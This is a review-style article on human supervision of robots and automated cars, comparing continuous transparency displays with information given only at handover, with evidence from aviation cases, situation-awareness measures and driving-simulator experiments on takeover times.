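# Continuous transparency versus information delivered only at handover in robot supervision

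## What does each design show the operator, and when?

Robots that deliver food, restock shelves and explore tunnels do most of the job by themselves, while a person, often in another building or country, watches and takes control when they fail. In Seoul, delivery robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human help, and one operator supervises more than 20 of them, up from two or three when the service began, according to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026). About 60 workers in Manila watch over robots that restock convenience stores in Japan. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it (Human Progress, *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*). *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* (Holistic News) reports that each operator supervises up to 50 robots,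 which run alone 96 percent of the time. At that rate, an average of two robots would need the same operator at any given moment, so 50 is probably a ceiling.

Continuous transparency keeps the robot's state, reasoning or expected next steps on the operator's screen the whole time, even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Handover-only delivery withholds that information until control is about to pass to the operator.

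The passage of control from automation to a person is a takeover, and the signal by which the automation asks for one is a takeover request. A takeover has roughly five stages, which overlap in practice:

- **Notice** that something is wrong, or that an alarm has gone off.
- **Orient**: drop the current task and find the right robot and camera view.
- **Understand** what the robot was doing and why it failed.
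- **Decide** whether to steer it, give it a new instruction or leave it alone.
- **Act** on the controls.

Orienting usually interrupts an operator's other work. In the user study in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), participants had to pause a primary task each time a nursing robot needed their help. The last stage, taking manual control, also takes time. Across 20 trials in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), 3 to 10 seconds passed between stopping the robot and getting effective manual control of it. That interval excludes the time needed to notice a problem before stopping the robot. Takeover time, the usual measure, covers more because it runs from the takeover request, or from the failure if there is no request, to the person's first effective control action.

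How much of this work remains when the request arrives depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention that allows for both sustained monitoring and brief monitoring prompted by an alert. *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a start-up, Aktoria Robotics, that hires out remote operators to step in when a robot gets stuck or meets an unfamiliar object. An operator who joins in that way may know nothing about the robot's last ten minutes.

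### Situation awareness and its measures

Situation awareness is the human-factors term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. These three levels come from a 1995 model by Mica Endsley, and most later work uses them. When a delivery robot stops at a kerb, an operator at the first level sees that it has stopped. At the second level, the operator understands that a parked van is blocking the ramp, and at the third, the operator expects the robot to reverse into the cycle lane. In Endsley's model, the levels build on one another, so an operator who has not seen the van cannot predict that the robot will reverse.

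A display can provide information, but it cannot ensure that the operator notices it. In the bolting trials, the operator completed the task in 19 of 20 attempts. In the failed attempt, the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice, although the interface showed the robot's full posture throughout.

Researchers therefore need to find out what the operator knows. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks the operator questions with checkable answers, such as which robot has stopped, why, and where it will be in a minute. Endsley also devised this technique, and the strongest evidence for it comes from Endsley's own meta-analyses. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that in the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it detected the expected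 difference between conditions 94 percent of the time. This test is a little circular, since it counts the measure as right whenever it agrees with the researchers' theory. SAGAT also needs a simulator, because researchers cannot pause activity on a real pavement.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is far cheaper. After the run, operators rate their own experience on scales, and the short form combines three ratings:

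awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the operator had to give. Two of the three terms concern attention, which partly explains why SART scores correlate with workload questionnaires. People also cannot report what they missed, so an operator who never saw the stuck wheel may feel well informed and say so. The outcome also influences ratings given afterwards, because operators feel they understood a run that happened to end well. Most of the studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness* that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation between them.

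Researchers still use SART, in which operators rate their own awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports higher SART scores with touch feedback, alone or together with a visual display, than with a visual display alone. These scores suggest that operators felt better informed. They may also have known more, but self-ratings can't establish that.

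Measuring gaze or behaviour avoids the problem of self-report, but both measures have limits. An eye tracker records where the operator looked and for how long, which is evidence of perception but reveals little about understanding. Behaviour can also be misread. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and to step in once, by placing a waypoint, when they thought it was in trouble. Everyone saw the same recorded run up to that point. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users. The others waited on purpose because they knew the robot sometimes freed itself, so the novices' earlier response was not a sign of better awareness. (Only five participants counted as experienced, so the pattern among experts is tentative.) Some researchers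 instead ask operators to think aloud. Remote ship operators did this during five sessions for *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), and the researchers sorted their remarks by Endsley's three levels. This method yields ideas for a display but no score for comparing two displays.

Awareness scores predict task performance only weakly on average. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measured awareness and task performance, or about 7 percent of the variance. Individual effects plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. A display that raises awareness scores may therefore do little to improve the takeover, so studies of the two designs need to measure both awareness and takeover performance.

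### What a transparent display contains

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes two nearly opposite meanings of "transparency" in this field. In teleoperation, where a person drives a robot from a distance, a system is transparent when delays are so short and feedback so good that the operator hardly notices the robot and seems to handle the remote object directly. In supervision, a system is transparent when the operator can see what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. The same operator may need both in turn. A worker in Manila needs supervisory transparency while the robot stacks cans alone, then the teleoperation kind once the headset is on. Continuous transparency and handover-only delivery both concern supervisory transparency.

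The commonest scheme for sorting what an operator might see is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It has three levels, which parallel Endsley's. A robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers, a simulated robot that researchers have used to test the model, gives an example of each:

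- **SAT level 1, current actions and plans.** The display shows where the mule is, where it is heading and how much of its resources remains.
- **SAT level 2, reasoning.** The display shows the main motive behind the current plan, such as saving time.
- **SAT level 3, projected outcomes.** The display shows when the mule should arrive and what resources it will have used by then. Uncertainty about those forecasts belongs here too.

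A designer can show some SAT levels and omit others, whereas each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the reasoning behind it.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with the mule in which each participant used four versions of the display while also scanning for threats. The simplest version showed only basic information, and the others successively added reasoning, projections and uncertainty. When the display included projections, participants answered SAGAT-style questions about the mule's reasoning better than when it showed only basic information and reasoning, and they also predicted its future state better. Adding uncertainty did not improve these results further. Workload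 did not differ between versions.

### Two designs that differ in timing

Each of the four versions of the mule's display stayed on screen throughout the mission. The experiment varied the type and amount of information but not its timing, so it cannot show whether the same information would have been as useful to participants if it had appeared only when the mule needed help.

Continuous transparency and handover-only delivery differ in when the operator gets information. The content and amount can vary in either design. A continuous display might show only the robot's position and current task, while a handover message might set out all three SAT levels in a dense paragraph. Either design can also include a takeover request. So if a study compares a detailed continuous display with a beep alone, and the display does better, the reason may be the information itself rather than its timing.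 A clean test would give both groups the same facts and the same alarm, and vary only when the facts arrive.

Every real system shows the operator something before the handover. The Seoul robots report their status to an operations centre. The interface that Jiang and colleagues used showed a live map with the robot's planned path, the camera feeds, the state of the network connection, and any errors. A "handover-only" design therefore keeps a basic picture on screen and withholds further detail until the handover, usually the robot's reasoning and projections. Designers can disagree about what counts as basic, so two designs with this label can show different amounts before the handover.

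### Forty seconds in a stockroom

In a hypothetical example, a robot in a shop's stockroom is lifting shrink-wrapped trays of bottles with a suction gripper. It fails to grasp one tray three times in 40 seconds, then asks for help. In both designs, the operator's console has a status light and a small camera picture, and sounds the same alarm.

| Time | In the stockroom | What continuous transparency adds | What handover-only delivery adds |
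|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The arm reaches for the tray. | Target and chosen grip; 90% chance of success | Nothing |
| 8 s | The first grasp fails. | Suction lost; next attempt 3 cm to the left; 70% chance | Nothing |
| 22 s | The second grasp fails and drags the tray towards the shelf edge. | Suction lost again; likely cause, torn wrapping; next attempt slower; 40% chance | Nothing |
| 38 s | The third grasp fails. | No untried grip left; next step, a request for help | Nothing |
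| 40 s | The robot sends a takeover request. | The full record remains on screen | Three failures, likely cause, the tray's position and a clip of the last attempt |

At 22 seconds, an operator with the continuous display could know that the wrapping is probably torn and step in before the tray goes over the edge. With handover-only delivery, the status light is still green. An operator who happened to be watching the camera picture might see the arm come away empty and suspect a problem, but would have to guess at the cause.

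By 40 seconds both consoles contain the same essential facts, but the operators differ in how much they still have to read. With handover-only delivery, the operator has to read all of it while an alarm sounds. With continuous transparency, an operator who was watching this robot may have almost nothing left to read. One who was busy with one of twenty others has as much to read as the handover-only operator, and can catch up only because this continuous display keeps a record. A display that showed just the present state would show that operator the third failure but not the first two.

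Takeover time can also be misleading in this example. Suppose the operator with the continuous display steps in at 25 seconds. No request has gone out, so takeover time is measured from the first failure and comes to 17 seconds. The operator with handover-only delivery acts at 46 seconds, six seconds after the request, and so gets a better score of 6 seconds despite acting 21 seconds later than the other operator.

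Finally, suppose the gripper's sensor had registered the third grasp as a success while the tray lay on the floor. This would be a silent failure, which the automation neither detects nor announces. The robot would have sent no request, so the handover-only console would have shown just a green light and a camera picture.

Most direct comparisons of the two designs come from driving, because partly automated cars hand control back to ordinary motorists within seconds. Researchers therefore have a pressing reason to time takeovers, and they have many motorists to test in simulators. Trained robot supervisors are much harder to recruit. The driving results apply only partly to robot supervision, because a remote console differs from a driver's seat.

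## What reasons are there to expect one design to beat the other?

The arguments for both designs predate the driving experiments, and most come from aircraft cockpits, air traffic control and factory control rooms. People who favour continuous display usually point to accidents in which automation hid a growing problem. Those who prefer to hold detail back usually argue that a supervisor can attend to very little at once.

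### The feedback argument

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used this case to argue that the problem was poor feedback, disputing the common view that aircraft had too much automation. The autopilot could take over the flying, but it could not cope with every abnormality and gave the crew no warning that it was nearing its limit. Norman imagined the captain handing the controls to the first officer instead. As the engine weakened, the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for a reason.

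Another of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on landing at Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The captain rarely answered the first officer's calls, so the silence seemed normal. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman concludes that a supervisor can lose track of what a human pilot is doing in the same way as they can lose track of an autopilot.

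These cases support continuous transparency less than they seem to, because the crews already had a continuous display of a kind. An autopilot of that era turned the pilots' own control wheel, so they could see its correction growing. Norman also describes a three-engined jet losing fuel from one wing. Its control wheel had slowly turned to the right, but neither pilot noticed until the second officer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading. When Norman and others informally re-enacted the leak in a simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's movement, despite having read the accident report.

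The help in the real incident came from a remark about something that had changed. Norman wanted automation to give feedback like this, continually but unobtrusively, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. Existing attempts gave either too little information or so much that they resembled a nagging "back-seat driver". A screen that shows everything all the time could easily give too much as well.

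Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call what Norman found missing "observability". A system is observable when its users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. This roughly covers SAT levels 1 and 3 but leaves out reasoning. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators who see changes as they happen should be able to anticipate the next state and quickly recognise an abnormal pattern.

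Christoffersen and Woods pair observability with directability, the ability to redirect the automation smoothly when the user sees a need. An operator who learns at 22 seconds that the wrapping is torn can use that knowledge only if the console lets them tell the stockroom robot to put the tray down. If the only option is a full manual takeover, the operator may reasonably wait.

### The out-of-the-loop problem and the automation conundrum

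A pilot flying by hand is part of a control loop, comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing and correcting the difference. Once automation makes the corrections, the pilot is "out of the loop" and may no longer know the aircraft's state well enough to take over. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can expand the operator's problems because designers leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

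In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley lists three sources of the problem: operators monitor poorly or trust too much, the automation changes the feedback they receive, and they process information passively because they are no longer doing the task. Continuous transparency directly addresses only the change in feedback. An operator can still stop looking at an informative screen, and watching a robot's reasoning scroll past is still passive.

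In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls it the automation conundrum that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less aware its operators will be and the less able to take over. A more reliable robot can still be better overall. Suppose an upgrade cuts a robot's failures from 100 a month to 10, while the share its supervisor fails to rescue rises from 5 to 30 percent. Unrescued failures fall from five a month to three, but each remaining failure is six times as likely to go unrescued.

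Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss transparency as a possible "free lunch" that would ease the conundrum by keeping the supervisor ready while the robot stays reliable. But the supervisor would have to keep reading the display as failures became rarer, and the conundrum itself is a reason to doubt that. The size of the effect in real workplaces is also uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that related models, which predict performance from the level of automation, may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

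### The dark cockpit and management by exception

Airliners already withhold a lot of information from their pilots. Airbus training slides (2017) describe a "dark cockpit" rule, under which a panel with no white lights means that the systems are set and the aircraft is fit to fly. Under a "need to see" rule, the systems screen shows the doors before engine start, the engines during the start and the wheels afterwards. When something fails, the crew gets the data needed to analyse the failure, the actions to take and a list of what no longer works. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, similarly advises in *Consideration for Alerting* (2013) that only abnormal conditions the crew needs to know about should cause an alert.

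A single light on a dark panel is easy to find. A Boeing 737 pilot told the management magazine Planet Lean that the light directs the crew straight to the affected system, so they can concentrate on managing the problem.

The dark cockpit resembles handover-only delivery mainly in how it treats equipment such as pumps and valves. The flight and navigation displays stay on, and Airbus tells pilots to monitor, announce, confirm and understand the display of the automation's current modes. Aviation therefore gives good support for hiding a robot's normal motor temperatures but much less for hiding its plans. Schutte and Willshire also warn in *Designing to Control Flight Crew Errors* that the dark cockpit, which designers introduced to reduce nuisance lights and alerts, may lull crews into inattention when combined with heavy automation.

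In management by exception, a person acts only when the system raises an alert. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea to writers on factory management, including Frederick Taylor in 1911. Taylor wanted an assistant to go through the reports and mark the unusual results, good and bad, so that the manager would have more time for broader policy. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener gave the modern version in 1988: "Don't clutter their world with reports, warnings, and messages of normal conditions." Taylor's managers were still better informed than a handover-only operator, since they regularly received a short summary that covered everything.

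Delivering information only at handover could save the operator a lot of attention. If each of 20 robots posts one new line about its reasoning every 15 seconds, the operator receives 80 lines a minute, nearly all about robots that will never need help. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that maintaining awareness can take more effort when there is extra information. They also give the opposing argument that operators may find it easier to judge an agent from information on the screen than to work out its condition themselves.

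What an operator read earlier may also be out of date by the time of a handover. Dekker and Woods gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher an imagined incident in a future system where aircraft choose their own routes. One aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb. Its last reported altitude was about 33,000 feet, but one participant objected that it could by then have been at 37,000. A robot operator who studied a plan two minutes ago could likewise be relying on outdated information. A handover message would describe the current situation. A live display would too, but the operator would have to read it again, which uses up some of the time that the earlier reading was meant to save.

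The same exercise exposed a problem with management by exception. The controllers considered taking charge of all the incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then merely sending out a warning. They agreed on none of these. Dekker and Woods describe a double bind: a supervisor who steps in early has too little evidence to justify it, and one who waits for the evidence may have no time left to act. An automatic alarm does not remove the dilemma, because its designers have to choose a threshold, and typically choose one that is too early or too late. (This was a small exercise with static radar pictures and no time limit, so it reveals difficulties in the decision but nothing about how long a takeover takes.)

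Dekker and Woods want automation to report continuously how much difficulty it is having with the task, much like the first officer Norman imagined. The stockroom robot does this by displaying its falling estimates of success, and an operator could see trouble coming from those estimates alone.

### Where each argument could fail

The argument for continuous transparency assumes that operators look at the display and take in what it shows. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one staff officer had noticed it, and called that officer to check. Operators are less likely to look when the system has gone a long time without failing, and in a later essay Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly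 complete, because supervisors learn to be complacent.

Handover-only delivery relies on the automation signalling the failure early enough. The 747 incident challenges this assumption because the autopilot was still working for most of it. An alarm set to go off when the autopilot failed would have left the crew almost no time. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, a deviation in the process, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is dealing with the deviation is not coping or soon will not be. A sensor can often detect an anomaly, but to detect an exception a robot must estimate its own competence, and that estimate may be wrong for the same reason the robot is failing.

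The operator also needs time to read the handover message. Norman contrasts airline crews, who may have minutes to respond when everything goes wrong, with drivers, who may have a second. The dark cockpit developed in a setting where operators often have minutes, although the 747's crew did not. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, argue that the demands on people's thinking and coordination grow as an unexpected event unfolds, so a handover message is likely to arrive when the operator is least free to study it.

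How much a continuous display helps depends on how long the operator has to respond. Suppose the handover message takes 8 seconds to read, and an operator with a continuous display is already up to date at half of all handovers. The display then saves 8 seconds at those handovers and nothing at the rest, an average of 4 seconds. This hardly matters if the robot can safely wait two minutes, but if the operator has only 10 seconds in total, the 8 seconds saved could decide the outcome.

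### Predictions for the experiments

These arguments were not written as forecasts for a direct comparison, but they imply different results in four situations, assuming that both designs contain the same facts and sound the same alarm.

| Situation | Prediction from the case for continuous transparency | Prediction from the case for holding detail back |
|---|---|---|
| Announced failure with ample time | Operators know more when the request arrives, and their first decision is faster or better. | Takeovers are about equally good, and operators have less to read beforehand. |
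| Silent failure | More operators notice the problem, and they notice it sooner. | Handover-only delivery has no advantage, but the continuous display helps little if operators have stopped reading it. |
| Long quiet period before the failure | Feedback keeps operators in the loop, so the advantage lasts. | Operators look less and less, so the advantage shrinks towards zero. |
| Short time budget | The advantage is largest, because there is no time to read a message. | A brief message about the one relevant fact beats a full display that the operator has to search. |

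An announced failure with ample time is the weakest test because a small difference there is consistent with the arguments for both designs. Long quiet periods and short time budgets are more informative because the predictions differ. A silent failure mostly tests whether people read the continuous display. In any of these situations, finding no difference could mean that the extra information was useless or that nobody looked at it, and takeover times alone cannot show which explanation is right.

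## Does a continuously visible display beat a takeover alert alone?

Researchers usually study this question in a driving simulator. The car drives itself while the driver does something else, such as taking a quiz on a tablet, until the automation reaches a limit and the driver has to take control. Some drivers get only an alert, while others also have a display that changes as the automation becomes less reliable. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2022, and they tested prototype displays.

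A "better takeover" can mean better awareness before the failure, a shorter takeover time after the request, or better control of the car from then on. Awareness is whether the driver sees trouble coming. Researchers infer it from SAGAT answers, from where the driver looks, and from whether the driver prepares or acts before any request. Quality of control is how well the driver handles the car after taking over, for example how near it comes to a collision. A short takeover time doesn't guarantee good control, because a driver can seize the wheel within a second and swerve into an occupied lane.

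### Sixty drivers and a confidence bar

*Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) describes a University of Iowa study that randomly assigned 60 drivers aged 25 to 40 to three groups. Each driver spent about 40 minutes on a simulated interstate highway at 65 miles per hour. The car drove itself most of the time, and the drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet to their right. The researchers promised an extra $15 for a high score, so drivers had a reason to keep looking at the tablet.

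Every group saw a green road icon while the automation was on. At a takeover request, a red steering wheel replaced the icon and a warning sounded. The alert-only group got no earlier warning, and by the time of the request the car had drifted almost completely out of its lane. A second group also had a "confidence bar" under the icon. The bar was full and green while the car could detect the lane lines, then shrank and turned yellow five seconds before the request. The third group had the same bar, plus a chime when it turned yellow.

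The car failed eight times in each drive and issued a takeover request for six of those failures. During the other two, it issued no request and the bar stayed full and green. The groups with a bar also had four false alarms, in which the bar turned yellow for five seconds and then recovered.

After the takeover request, drivers in both bar groups looked up from the tablet sooner than drivers in the alert-only group, and the chime made no significant difference to this. Drivers with both the bar and the chime took control faster than drivers with the bar alone or the alert alone. Steering, braking or pressing a button all counted as taking control.

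Gaspar and colleagues write that both bar groups took over more quickly than the alert-only group, but they report no significant difference between the bar alone and the alert alone. Their p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the displays had no real effect, also give little support to the bar. The p-value was 0.003 when they compared the chime group with the bar-only group, and 0.009 with the alert-only group. If the bar helped by itself, one would expect the difference from the alert-only group to be clearer. The report gives no average times, so the size of the chime's benefit is hard to judge. Shull, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) are more cautious in *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, a journal article with the same three conditions. They conclude that feedback combining sound and vision "may improve" takeovers, and make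 no such claim for the visual version.

The time to the first steering response did not differ significantly between groups, and if anything the alert-only drivers were quickest. The researchers suggest that unprepared drivers grabbed the wheel by instinct while prepared ones had other responses ready. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the same result would appear if the bar had no effect on steering. They also planned to analyse how far the car deviated after the request but report no comparison between the groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well drivers controlled the car.

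In the same experiment, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before three of the six takeover requests, to free the driver's attention. Drivers looked up sooner than when the tablet stayed on but took over more slowly, so a quick glance shouldn't be treated as a quick takeover. In the videos, some drivers looked confused or worried by the blank screen. Others finished their trivia question before responding to the request, which accounted for many of the slowest times.

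#### Trust and the silent failures

Gaspar and colleagues expected continuous feedback to raise trust, but the alert-only group reported more trust in the automation and more comfort with it. The researchers suggest that the bar groups had a more accurate view of an imperfect system. A simpler explanation is that false alarms lowered trust, since only the bar groups had them. Those drivers saw the automation's confidence fall ten times, and four of those times nothing happened.

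In each silent failure, the car drifted onto the right shoulder, and if the driver did nothing, the simulator eventually jerked it back into the lane. Only one of the 60 drivers took control in time on both occasions. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, drivers looked up after the jerk, and in seven they took control then, after the danger had passed. Afterwards the researchers asked drivers how likely they would have been to take control without an alert. The average answer was 3.88 on a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely), so drivers rated their chances as roughly even.

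During these silent failures, the bar displayed the automation's estimate of its own ability, and that estimate was wrong. A driver who checked the bar would have seen full confidence and might have gone back to the trivia. To catch the drift, the driver had to look at the road, and none of the three designs gave a reason to look at that moment. A display that compared the car's position with an independent measurement might have done better. The experiment did not include one, so its results do not show that continuous transparency is useless against silent failures in general.

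### The five-second head start

The bar groups had more information than the alert-only group, and they had it five seconds earlier. This early-warning confound is the main difficulty in interpreting the results, because takeover time is measured from the request and excludes any preparation before it. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. With an alert alone, the takeover time is three seconds. With a chime five seconds before the request, the same driver can look up and assess the situation in advance, wait with both hands on the wheel, and take over half a second after the request. The measured time falls by two and a half seconds, even though the driver does none of these steps faster.

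The simulated car was already losing the lane line when the bar turned yellow, so it could have given the alert-only group the same five-second head start by sounding a plain chime at that moment, with no bar on the screen. A fourth group with only that early chime would have shown how much the bar contributed. Without such a group, the best clue is the bar-only group, which got the same five seconds of warning visually and gained no clear advantage in takeover time. This suggests the gain came from the early sound.

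Making the takeover request five seconds sooner would have caused false alarms. The car's confidence fell ten times and recovered after four of those falls, so a request at every fall would have called drivers to the wheel four times unnecessarily. A yellow bar can show that confidence has dropped without requiring a response, which is probably the best argument for showing confidence continuously. The chime reduces that advantage because it also interrupts drivers at false alarms, and it makes the design more like a staged warning.

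In the University of Toronto thesis *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) tested a display that gave much earlier warning. The 36 drivers were 25 to 30 years old and had never used adaptive cruise control or automatic lane keeping. Nineteen of them received a takeover request, an icon with a two-second beep, six seconds before the automation failed. The other 17 had a reliability display of seven stacked bars that stayed on screen for the whole drive. It dropped to five bars 26 seconds before the failure, and lost one more at 20 seconds and again at 14. Six seconds before the failure, it fell below a red threshold, turned orange and gave the same beep. All the drivers also completed drives with no display.

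In predictable failures, the car followed the edge line into a right-turn lane at a junction, a limitation the drivers had learned about in training. In unpredictable failures, the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason. The table gives the share of drivers who took control before the failure began.

| Failure | No display (request group) | Takeover request | No display (reliability group) | Reliability display |
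|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5% | 37% | 18% | 94% |
| Unpredictable | 0% | 41% | 0% | 82% |

These are large differences, but Hopkins warns that the comparison is unfair to the takeover request. Every fall in the reliability display led to a failure, so drivers could treat the missing bars as a countdown. The Iowa experiment was fairer in this respect because it included false alarms. The instructions also differed. Drivers with the reliability display were told they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold, while drivers with the request were told that it meant they should take control and were not invited to act early.

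A real robot's confidence would rise and fall many times without a failure. An operator who had seen twenty harmless dips would have less reason to act on the next one, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show how quickly that would happen.

### Awareness before the failure

The experimental results are most consistent for awareness. Drivers generally anticipate trouble more often when a continuous display shows them information relevant to it, although one Toronto experiment shows that a display can also make them less watchful.

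Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, argued for feedback in cars, much as Norman had for aircraft. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set distance from the car in front but has limited braking power. A driver who can see how much of that power remains may learn which situations use it up.

Seppelt and Lee (2019) tested this in *Keeping the driver in the loop* with 48 drivers in a simulator. Their first experiment compared cruise control that gave separate warnings with cruise control that continuously displayed its state relative to its limits. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better, and more often acted before a failure. A second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined feedback, and the combination worked best. Sound helped here, as it did in the Iowa result,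 but it gave continuous feedback, whereas the Iowa chime marked a single moment. Seppelt and Lee conclude that cars should inform drivers about the automation's behaviour instead of only alerting them to failures.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues measured awareness more directly in *Automation Transparency*. Their 34 drivers did a visual search task on a tablet during a 20-minute simulated motorway journey with intermittent fog. One group saw a display of the automation's uncertainty, an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. The "heart rate" was 50 beats per minute in clear conditions and rose to 140 in thick fog, which interferes with the car's sensors. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase. The control group travelled through the same fog without the display.

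When asked SAGAT questions about the traffic midway through the journey, drivers with the heartbeat display answered more of them correctly (p = 0.037). The test pooled the answers even though each driver gave several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The eye-tracking results are more persuasive. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, drivers with the display shifted about 22 percentage points of their looking time away from the tablet, mostly to the road. The control group's attention hardly changed, although they could have seen the same fog through the windscreen.

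Although the heartbeat display made drivers more aware, they spent 12 percent of their time before the request looking at it, reported more effort, and completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather. Several disliked having to keep checking it. A newer simulator experiment, Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), places an uncertainty bar close to the video that the driver is watching and compares it with a design that pauses the video. The experiment is designed to measure gaze and usability, so it is more relevant to the drawbacks of watching a display than to takeovers.

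#### When a display makes drivers less watchful

A second Toronto experiment is the exception to the general pattern. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, reports a test of 24 new and 24 experienced drivers in situations with visible clues to what would happen next. In one situation, a line of cars came up behind a slow tractor and braked one after another, so an attentive driver could expect the car directly ahead to brake too. The driver had to intervene to avoid a collision in half of the situations, and the automation could handle the rest.

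A third of the drivers had a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another third also had takeover requests and a continuous display of the automation's capability. This display showed up to four green bars across the road ahead, and each additional bar meant that the car could cope with harder braking by the vehicle in front. The last third had all of this plus a small map of the surrounding traffic with possible conflicts marked.

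The researchers counted how often drivers acted or prepared to act, for example by moving a foot towards the brake, before the conflict became unmistakable. Compared with the basic display, the odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high with the traffic map and 3.8 times lower with capability bars and requests but no map. If drivers with the basic display had anticipated 20 percent of conflicts, these ratios would imply about 39 percent with the map and 6 percent with the bars and requests but no map. Drivers who had the bars but no map never intervened before the conflict became clear. They also looked at the clues later and for less time, and spent more time on the tablet.

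The bars that continuously displayed the automation's abilities may have encouraged drivers to leave everything to it, or the takeover requests that came with the bars may have done so. He and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because no group had the bars without the requests. Some drivers prepared to act and then waited for the request, which suggests that they were relying on it. The requests were always right in the experiment, so waiting was not foolish.

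The comparison between the two richer displays has fewer confounds. Both groups received identical requests at the same moment, and only one had the map, so the improvement between them came from continuous information. However, the map described the road, while the bars described the car. The map also left out vehicles irrelevant to a conflict, so the appearance of a tractor already hinted at one. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the map acting as an early warning.

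For a robot supervisor, a display that reads "grasp confidence high" would be the equivalent of the capability bars, and a view of the torn wrapping and the shelf edge would be the equivalent of the map. The Toronto result is a reason to doubt that a confidence display alone would keep a supervisor watching.

Time spent looking away is hard to interpret. Hopkins describes three earlier experiments in which a display showed drivers the automation's reliability or uncertainty. In two of them, drivers did less of their other task when they had the display. In the third, by Helldin and colleagues in 2013, they did more, yet they also took over faster than a group without the display. They may have looked away when the display showed that it was safe.

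### Speed after the request

The experiments had conflicting results on takeover speed. The table compares average takeover times in three of them, leaving out the Iowa experiment because it reported no averages.

| Experiment | Alert only | With a continuous display | How long before the alert the display showed trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunze and colleagues | 2.4 s | 2.1 s | About 40 s |
| Hopkins, predictable failure | 5.4 s | 3.0 s | At least 20 s |
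| Hopkins, unpredictable failure | 5.4 s | 3.3 s | At least 20 s |
| Van den Beukel and colleagues | 4.3 s | 4.9 s with an icon, 5.3 s with lights | Little or no head start |

Kunze and colleagues gave both groups the same takeover request, by sound and on screen, seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle. The groups' reaction times differed by 0.3 seconds, which was not significant. Both groups reacted within about two and a half seconds, so a display could have done little to speed them up. The researchers think the search task may have kept everyone alert enough to react quickly.

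Hopkins measured takeover times from the failure, so the table adds back the six seconds between the beep and the failure. The difference between the displays remained significant after allowing for how each group drove without one. Drivers had their hands on the wheel two to three seconds after the beep and then waited, often until the car began to go wrong, so the 5.4-second average does not mean they were slow to respond to the request. The display mainly affected when drivers chose to take over. Even with the reliability display, the average takeover came about three seconds after the beep, so most drivers probably did not act on the falling bars alone.

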